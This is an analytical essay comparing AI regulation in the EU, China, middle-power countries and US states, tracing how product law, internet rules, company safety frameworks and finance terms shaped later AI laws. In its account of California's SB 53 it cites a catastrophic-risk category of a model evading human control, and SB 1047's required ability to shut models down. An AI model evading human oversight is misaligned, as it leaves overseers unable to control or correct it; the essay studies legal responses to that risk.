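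A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants will have to do much the same under the AI Act. The essential requirements include managing risks, using suitable data, keeping records and making human oversight possible. The company assesses the program itself and adds the CE mark. Biometric systems are the main exception, but even their makers may be able to avoid an outside check by following official standards.

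*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act fits so closely into product law that it requires authorities to read "product" in the EU's market surveillance regulation as including AI systems. This is very strong evidence of a template effect, although the template came from an older body of law rather than an early AI rule.

According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, a draft of the EU's AI Act leaked in early 2021 resembled data protection guidelines. It would have required organizations using a high-risk system to make sure the people overseeing it could disregard its output without fear of negative consequences. The Commission dropped this requirement in April 2021 and let the organizations decide how to organize oversight, as long as they followed the provider's instructions.

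However, this choice is weaker evidence of path dependence than it looks. The EU wrote its 2008 framework for later laws to reuse, much as the NAIC writes model laws for states. The Commission also based most of the Act on the EU's treaty power over the internal market, which suits rules about selling goods. The Commission might have chosen the same structure even if the EU had regulated toys and lifts later.

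### What fitted badly

EU lawmakers designed this system mainly to prevent physical harm. A standard can specify how much weight a trampoline must bear, but it is much harder to specify how much worse a hiring program may treat one ethnic group than another. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the Act's repeated references to fundamental rights unusual for a law of this type.

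Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the real rule-making to happen in CEN and CENELEC, the two private organizations that write most European standards. Companies are well represented there, but consumer groups struggle to take part, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards. Each standard also costs a few hundred euros to read. Critics of standardization have made these complaints for decades, but the complaints are more serious when the standards deal with discrimination.

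Product law also focuses on the maker. An employer can use a well-built hiring program carelessly, but the 2021 draft gave users few duties beyond following the instructions. Lawmakers partly corrected this in the final Act by requiring some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

The Act relies on standards that the Commission expected in 2024 or 2025, in time for the Act's main duties. The standards were late, as were many of the national authorities, and in 2026 EU lawmakers postponed those duties, giving these delays as the reason. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

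General-purpose models fitted product law worst, because it starts from what the maker intends a product to do. The draft required chatbot providers to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that if someone used OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 to write social media posts, it was unclear who the provider was, and GPT-3 could not realistically add "#bot" to everything it wrote.

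EU governments added provisions on general-purpose systems to their version of the bill in 2022, and Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. The final Act's chapter on general-purpose models classifies the most capable ones by what they can do rather than by their purpose. Lawmakers had to give up the idea of a single purpose, but they kept much of the vocabulary of product law. For example, the chapter's definition covers a model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and "placed on the market" is a standard phrase in that law.

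### Two lists of product laws

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is used for one of several listed purposes, such as hiring, or is part of certain regulated products. The Act's first annex divides the existing laws on those products into two lists.

Section A contains laws that follow the 1985 approach, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer covered by one of these laws has to meet the AI Act's requirements as well as the product law's, and the assessment it already needs covers both. Section B contains older-style laws on products such as cars, aircraft and trains, with more detailed rules and a stronger role for public authorities. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to these products, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

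From the start, the EU's AI Act partly exempted some industries that already had older rules. For example, a company whose lifts use AI to detect people in the doorway has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on data, documentation and oversight. A company whose cars use AI to detect pedestrians follows vehicle law instead, and has to meet equivalent AI requirements only once the EU has added them.

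Banks are on neither list, but the Act lets them meet most of its quality management duties by following existing EU rules on internal governance.

### Machinery leaves, medical devices stay

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed the Act's duties, also moved machinery from the Section A list to the Section B list. The adopted text, available on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, has been in force since July 27, 2026.

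Machine makers will still face AI requirements. The Commission has to add these to the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by August 2, 2028, the same date as the AI Act's own duties for products. They must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. This is much firmer than the clause for aviation, under which the Commission only has to take the AI requirements into account when it makes certain new rules.

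EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no AI standards are available under machinery law yet. Until they are, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. A robot maker may therefore be officially outside most of the AI Act while using its standards to prove that the robot is safe.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component for every product on the lists. It excludes AI that only improves things such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. AI that stops a packaging robot's arm when someone comes near is a safety component, but AI that only reduces the robot's electricity use probably is not.

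Medical devices remain in Section A, and their makers must meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which of those requirements it can limit because they overlap with device law. Bodies that already certify devices can also assess whether devices meet the AI requirements under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

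The lighter treatment of existing products may matter as much as the lists. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The maker of the program in the earlier example, which flags bleeding on brain scans, would have a reason to release a version before August 2028 and then avoid major improvements. The FDA introduced its change plans to remove a similar incentive.

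### Who gets to leave?

Older product law made an exit possible for both machinery and medical devices, so it does not explain why only machinery got one. Parliament's March 2026 position would have moved the Section A laws to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. In the final negotiations that May, lawmakers agreed to move only machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. MedTech Europe represents device makers and had wanted the same treatment, so it may have exaggerated the role of politics, but Germany does have an unusually large machinery industry.

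The industry's figures also call for some caution. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology trade group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" and estimated that a typical small manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year. But Section A already let manufacturers combine the two sets of requirements in one assessment, and some of the savings may disappear when the Commission adds AI requirements to machinery law.

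Medical devices could still move to Section B through a separate reform of medical device law, which the Commission proposed on December 16, 2025. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026), TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing companies, warned of a "sector exit" from the AI Act. Its members earn money from independent checks, but they also know how the checks work.

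So far the EU has moved only one sector, machinery, from its general AI law to the sector's older rules, and those rules must include most of the general law's requirements. This exemption is weaker than the one Colorado gave its insurers. Carrying the requirements over depends on the Commission writing adequate machinery rules by 2028. If it is late, as the standards bodies were, the difference between the two exemptions could become much smaller for a while.

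### China: one technology at a time

China started with types of AI instead of either industries or a general law. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), in *Lessons From the World’s Two Experiments in AI Governance*, describe this as a "vertical" approach with some horizontal tools. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, led the work on all of these rules:

| Rule | In effect | Reused | Added |
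|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Security assessments from 2018 internet rules | Algorithm registry |
| "Deep synthesis", or synthetic media | January 2023 | Registry and security assessments | Consent for altering a person's face or voice |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Registry, security assessments and labels for synthetic media | Duties on training data |
| Labeling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Earlier labeling duties | Detailed rules on visible and hidden labels |

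The 2022 rule required companies to spread "positive energy", avoid price discrimination and stop their algorithms from overworking delivery drivers. In his longer studies of how China makes these rules, Matt Sheehan traces these requirements to particular controversies. The Communist Party had worried since about 2017 that news apps such as Toutiao let algorithms rather than editors choose what people read. The provisions on drivers followed a widely read 2020 magazine article about the pressure delivery apps put on them. These controversies explain the rule's choice of subjects better than any earlier AI rule does.

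Earlier rules explain why later ones use the same tools. Under the registry, companies give the government information about their algorithms, such as the sources of training data and possible security risks. A company with a video app, for example, registers the algorithm that recommends videos. When it adds a face-swapping feature, it registers that algorithm under the rule on synthetic media, and when it launches a public chatbot, it may have to register again and complete a security assessment. Because the company and the officials already know the procedure, each new rule is easier to introduce than a new system would be.

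The rules also share an unusual test for which services need registration and security assessments: those with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilization". The regulator had used the same test in its 2018 internet rules. The shared wording makes the copying easy to trace, but the same agency led the drafting each time, so it was largely reusing its own work, as the OCC did with its guidance on bank models.

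The terms in China's rules became outdated faster than the regulatory tools did. Sheehan found that the technology company Tencent had promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfake". The regulator and two other agencies issued the deep synthesis rule on November 25, 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. The rule's definition was broad enough to include software that generates text, and O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan treated deep synthesis and generative AI as the same thing. The regulator nevertheless published a draft rule on "generative AI" in April 2023. It left the older rule in force, so a chatbot company can fall under both.

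In this case, a company's preferred term became law but did little to limit later rules. Chinese regulators can issue a new measure within months, and some of their requirements are so vague that they mainly give officials discretion. Regulators can therefore get around an outdated definition more easily than a legislature that has to amend a statute.

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan thought the separate rules could become building blocks for a general AI law, as earlier internet rules did for China's Cybersecurity Law. There are some signs of this. In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules on AI that imitates human personalities, which would also require security assessments, and in January 2026 an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect with a short article on AI. But that article is much narrower than a general law, and the regulator can keep adding separate rules because the registry already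 connects them.

### Countries that rely on older regulators

Many other countries have neither a general AI law like the EU's nor a series of rules like China's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models. These include the EU, France and Germany, but not the United States or China. The paper counts only provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating systems, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

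The researchers found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Of these, 25 were sectoral, and they contained 97 of the 382 provisions. Both shares are about a quarter, so sectoral texts had about as many provisions on average as the others. However, the researchers defined a sector broadly, including criminal law, elections and the courts. Financial services had 21 provisions and health had 8, together less than 8 percent of the total.

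The sectoral texts came from only ten of the twenty places. Canada was among the ten with none, even though its bank supervisor extended its guideline on model risk to AI in 2025. That guideline is about AI in general, so it apparently did not qualify. The mapping therefore understates how much of ordinary AI regulation is sectoral.

Governments without a general AI law mostly rely on guidance and existing regulators. Only two of the 16 texts from the United Kingdom were binding, and both were sectoral. Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, while binding rules from its courts and electoral authorities are already in force. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified across all 20 places, 113 existed before AI regulation became an issue. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI had enforcement powers, and one of those four was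 only proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

Finance shows the advantage of an existing regulator most clearly. All five financial texts were guidance or recommendations, but the researchers classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable in practice. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection, whereas a ministry that publishes advice for the public does not supervise its readers. The legal basis seems to matter less, since those of the financial texts ranged from consumer protection to rules against money laundering.

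The disadvantage is that an older regulator usually has authority over only the firms it already supervises. A bank supervisor, for example, can ask how a bank uses a chatbot but usually has no power over the company that trained the model. Of the 97 sectoral provisions, 25 applied to providers. Only four of those called for evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four was enforceable.

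Rules on reporting incidents have the same limitation. Several countries rely on existing channels for reporting cyberattacks, data breaches or suspicious payments. If a bank's chatbot gave thousands of customers harmful financial advice without leaking data, breaking down or moving money suspiciously, the bank might not have to report it, because none of the existing triggers would apply. But regulators can adapt a trigger, as Israel's anti-money-laundering authority does by asking firms to report suspicions that involve generative AI or deepfakes.

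South Korea's experience suggests that a general law does not necessarily end this dependence. The country has a binding AI law and a decree under it, but during the period studied neither created a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only provision for such reporting was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, under which reports go through the financial regulator's existing system. The government was consulting on a further rule that might fill part of the gap.

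### Does starting general make a difference?

Starting with a general law probably spared the EU from depending on the first industry to get AI rules. Nothing in the AI Act resembles the way Colorado's exemption cites the state's insurance law by section number. The Act depends instead on product-safety law, an older and broader body of law from which it took its structure, its reliance on private standards and its focus on the maker's intentions.

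Product-safety law has the advantage of covering many industries, so no single industry controls its vocabulary, whereas insurers influenced the meaning of "unfair discrimination". It also gave companies a procedure many of them already knew. But its breadth may make it harder to replace, because manufacturers, certification firms, standards bodies and authorities across the EU all depend on it. Moving machinery to Section B strengthens that dependence, since product regulators will now oversee AI in machinery under their own law.

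China's reuse of the registry looks easier to undo because one agency led the work and could change the procedure without persuading a legislature or dozens of industries. Countries without a general AI law depend most on older regulators, but often because they have nothing else yet. Kenya, Chile and Nigeria have drafted general bills, so their current arrangements may not last.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of order. The EU, China and the countries in the mapping differ in their courts, parties, industries and administrative traditions, any of which could explain their choices. The EU's treaties limit its powers, and China also uses its rules to control information. Schwab and colleagues chose their sample deliberately, so their results may not apply elsewhere. They also based their categories partly on the EU's Act, which may bias the results in the EU's favor.

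The cases are also not independent. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect their country's AI bill to pass in its present form, and one said the text was closely modeled on the EU's. If Chile passed it anyway, the law would contain ideas from European product safety even though Chile had never regulated those products in the same order.

The template effect is strong in both the EU and China, but the templates came mainly from product and internet rules that predate the first AI rules. The vocabulary effect is strong in the EU, where product terms remained even in the chapter on general-purpose models. It was brief in China, where a competing term soon appeared alongside "deep synthesis". The capacity effect is clearest in countries without a general AI law, because their financial supervisors can make firms take even guidance seriously. China's registry probably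 also adds to its regulator's knowledge, though outsiders can't easily tell how officials use the information. The carve-out effect exists in the EU but depends on new machinery rules. It has no obvious equivalent in China, which has no general AI law to carve an industry out of.

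## Laws on the most advanced AI models

The newest AI laws cover companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators call frontier models. Bank, insurance and medical device regulators were not supervising these companies when legislators began writing the laws. If early sector rules shape every later AI rule, even these laws should show their influence.

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and amended it extensively in March 2026. Connecticut included a narrower provision in a 2026 law on online safety, and Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026.

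### What the laws require

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53* (2025). The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

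Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue is about to release such a model. It must already have published a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). When it releases the model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A company with $200 million in revenue and an equally powerful model would have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

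California lets large AI developers decide in their own frameworks how much risk is acceptable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its framework, so a vague framework is safer for the developer than a precise one. Medical device makers with change plans have less freedom, because the FDA can reject the pass mark they propose for changes to a device.

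Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so on a literal reading a company would not have to report a theft that had not yet hurt anyone.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Connecticut adopted little beyond these protections. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires a similar channel and bans retaliation, but caps fines at $1,000 per violation. According to Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation*, the protections largely mirror California's, and developers don't have to disclose anything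 to the public.

### From company policies to law

Legislators acknowledged that they were building on what companies already did. SB 53's findings state that the major developers have "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own by May 2024, when leading AI companies made similar promises to governments at a summit in Seoul. SB 53 also lets developers comply by putting the required information in a model card or system card, which companies were already publishing with their models.

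Anthropic loosely based the "AI safety levels" in its policy on an older system from laboratory biology, the biosafety levels that set out how carefully laboratories should handle dangerous organisms. The general idea of stricter precautions for more dangerous capabilities then passed from company practice into law, without the numbered levels.

The other main source was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a "safety and security protocol", defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing a model's risks. SB 53 renamed it a "frontier AI framework" and kept that phrase in the definition.

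SB 1047 would have required much more than companies had promised. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Operators of large computing clusters would have had duties too. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He then commissioned an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 cites the report in its findings. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as SB 53's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

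*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones resembling industry practice became law. The route from SB 1047 to SB 53 broadly fits that description. The laws may therefore have inherited the weaknesses of the companies' policies. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as help with bioterrorism.

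Two definitions came from governments. The threshold of 10^26 operations dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". This wording closely follows the European Parliament's proposed amendments of June 2023. EU lawmakers later replaced the term "foundation model" in the AI Act with "general-purpose AI model". California's definition has therefore outlasted its probable source, which was a draft general law rather than a sector rule.

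### One template, several versions

The table compares the vetoed bill with the three broadest state laws. The Illinois column uses an engrossed version of the bill, from before final passage.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | California, SB 53 | New York, as amended | Illinois bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety document | "Safety and security protocol" | "Frontier AI framework" | "Frontier AI framework" | "Frontier AI framework" |
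| Model size | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Main harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million | Over 50 people or $1 billion | Over 50 people or $1 billion | Over 50 people or $1 billion |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
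| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

CSIS gives a 15-day deadline for Illinois, so legislators may have changed that detail later.

New York is the best test of whether the first law, California's SB 53, influenced later ones, because New York's legislature passed a different bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That bill, the RAISE Act, would have barred the release of models posing certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments aligned it with California's law.

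New York's law matches California's in detail as well as in general principles. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats the ten matters that California requires a company's framework to address, in the same order and almost the same words. One difference is that New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these matters, rather than how it "approaches" them. New York also copied California's finding about companies' voluntary frameworks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that California's text replaced much of the original.

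The numbers are even better evidence than the wording. Earlier state bills set the threshold at 100 casualties, and nothing about AI makes 50 a more natural choice, yet New York and Illinois both ended up with 50. If Hochul had signed the original RAISE Act in the summer of 2025, California might have faced pressure to match New York instead. But she and Newsom both preferred lighter rules than their legislatures first passed, and the companies wanted one standard, so New York might have weakened its act anyway, though probably not by adopting these ten items.

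Illinois also kept the ten items. Its law took much from California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but it was the first to require independent audits. The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely resembles the one in SB 1047. Both require a developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and to keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The idea of required audits therefore survived California's veto, and the lighter law did not stop Illinois from going further.

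In his signing statement, Newsom called California's law a blueprint for other states (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models everywhere.

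CSIS instead attributes the similarities to the same people having worked on many of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the code and the California report. This overlap explains why governments in several places settled on published frameworks and risk assessments, but not why ten items match in the same order, which requires someone to have copied the text.

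### Looking for the older sectors

SB 53 contains almost none of the distinctive language of the earlier sector rules. It does not require companies to keep a model inventory, arrange "effective challenge", test for unfair discrimination or submit a predetermined change control plan. It requires them to publish a model's "intended uses", but the phrase has none of the consequences it has in device law, and it already appeared in model cards. The whistleblower sections cite and rely on general employment law.

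The audit clauses are an exception. An intermediate version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030 and a summary that "fairly presents, in all material respects" the result, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators deleted the clause before the bill passed. Accountants use nearly the same words in their opinions on companies' financial statements. The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which is also the name of the American accounting profession's rules.

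This vocabulary may not fit well, because accounting standards can require auditors to be independent and keep proper records but can't explain how to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. The Illinois bill partly addresses this by also requiring auditors to have experience with experts in frontier model safety. A 2026 California bill would have a state agency publish safety standards and would define who counts as an AI auditor. The State Assembly's analysis lists California's Board of Accountancy among the bodies set up by existing law.

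New York created the office that will enforce the RAISE Act inside its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises the state's banks and insurers and wrote its 2024 letter on insurers' use of AI. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and share the cost of running the office, much as banks and insurers already pay for their own supervision.

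The department may also have affected the wording of the amended RAISE Act. Since 2017, its cybersecurity rule has required banks and insurers to report certain events within 72 hours "from a determination" that one has occurred. The amended act also counts its 72 hours "from a determination." But the 72-hour limit itself was already in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, so at most the phrase came from the cybersecurity rule.

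### Finance terms in company governance

Banks often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The staff who take a risk, such as lending officers, manage it from day to day. A separate risk department sets limits and checks their work, and internal auditors check both. In 2022 Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Britain, proposed the same arrangement for AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI*. For example, the team training a model would be in the first line, and internal auditors who report to the board would be in the third.

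The EU's 2025 code of practice divides responsibility in much the same way, between people who own a risk, those who support and monitor the risk owners, and those who provide assurance that the system works. Schuett's colleague Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the working group on companies' internal governance, so researchers familiar with the banking model had a direct way to influence the code. He also reviewed a draft of the California report. SB 53 requires only "internal governance practices" and leaves their form to the company.

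The term "risk tolerance", how much risk an organization will accept to achieve its goals, is weaker evidence of borrowing from finance. Engineers and safety managers use it as well as bankers, and NIST adapted the definition in its AI framework from an international standard for risk management in general. In Seoul, the companies expressed the same idea without the banking vocabulary when they promised to set thresholds at which risks would be "intolerable".

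### Regulating AI companies like drug makers or banks

Some proposals have explicitly borrowed from the rules for an older sector. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended adapting the FDA's approach to foundation models. Developers would have to show that their models are safe and get approval at set stages. A year later, the institute's *New rules?* drew lessons for AI from the regulation of medicines, finance and climate change. The state laws adopted neither idea, and they let a company release a model without anyone's permission.

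The analogy with medicines is useful mainly for comparing who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a product works before selling it, whereas California must show that an AI company broke its own framework or another duty. The analogy is weaker for testing, because a drug trial tests a product for a particular disease at a particular dose, and a general-purpose model has no such fixed use.

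The US government considered something closer to requiring approval before release in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

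Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a much stricter law in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The evaluators resemble the examiners whom American supervisors station permanently at the largest banks, and the power to block training resembles the FDA's power to withhold approval. These similarities alone do not show that the plan drew on banking or drug rules.

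David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The charge is that leading companies want rules they can afford and their competitors cannot. This is a weak objection to SB 53, since most of the law's duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. It is a stronger objection to requiring testing and permission, because a competitor would face the full cost just as it caught up with the leading companies. Few people outside those companies can judge the most advanced models, so the evaluators might come from them or hope to work for them later. Culpepper warned of a similar problem with expert committees.

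But lighter rules can also serve the companies' interests. The main duty in SB 53 came from their own policies, and industry opposition helped remove compulsory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it doesn't justify ruling out further requirements later.

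### Federal plans

Congress could still replace the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the leading companies would be audited twice a year and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. After the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible.

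California and New York both prepared for federal rules. Their agencies can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. California's Department of Technology must also recommend any updates to the law's main definitions by January 1, 2027, and align them with federal definitions where that suits the law's purposes. These clauses make the state laws easier to fit into a federal system, which works against lock-in.

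### A limit on the claim

The earlier sector rules have had little influence on these laws. There is no good evidence of a template effect from banking, insurance or device rules, and the vocabulary effect is limited to some accounting phrases and a way of dividing responsibility inside companies. The capacity effect is clearest in New York, where a financial regulator will apply its supervisory experience and methods to AI developers. California and Illinois assigned the reports to emergency agencies, which have no comparable history of supervising companies' models.

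These laws contain no exemption for banks, insurers or device makers, probably because such firms rarely train frontier models and so had little reason to seek one. Colorado's insurers needed an exemption because the general law covered the same decisions as the state's insurance law. The frontier laws concern different companies and a different kind of harm, and their drafters had company policies and a vetoed bill to work from.

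The claim that early sector rules shape all later AI rules is therefore too broad. But order mattered a good deal among the frontier laws, since New York replaced a text its legislature had already passed with one that California had enacted first. That supports the weak claim about order. The strong claim would require the California text to remain in place after a serious attempt to replace it, and no such attempt in Congress has yet succeeded or failed.
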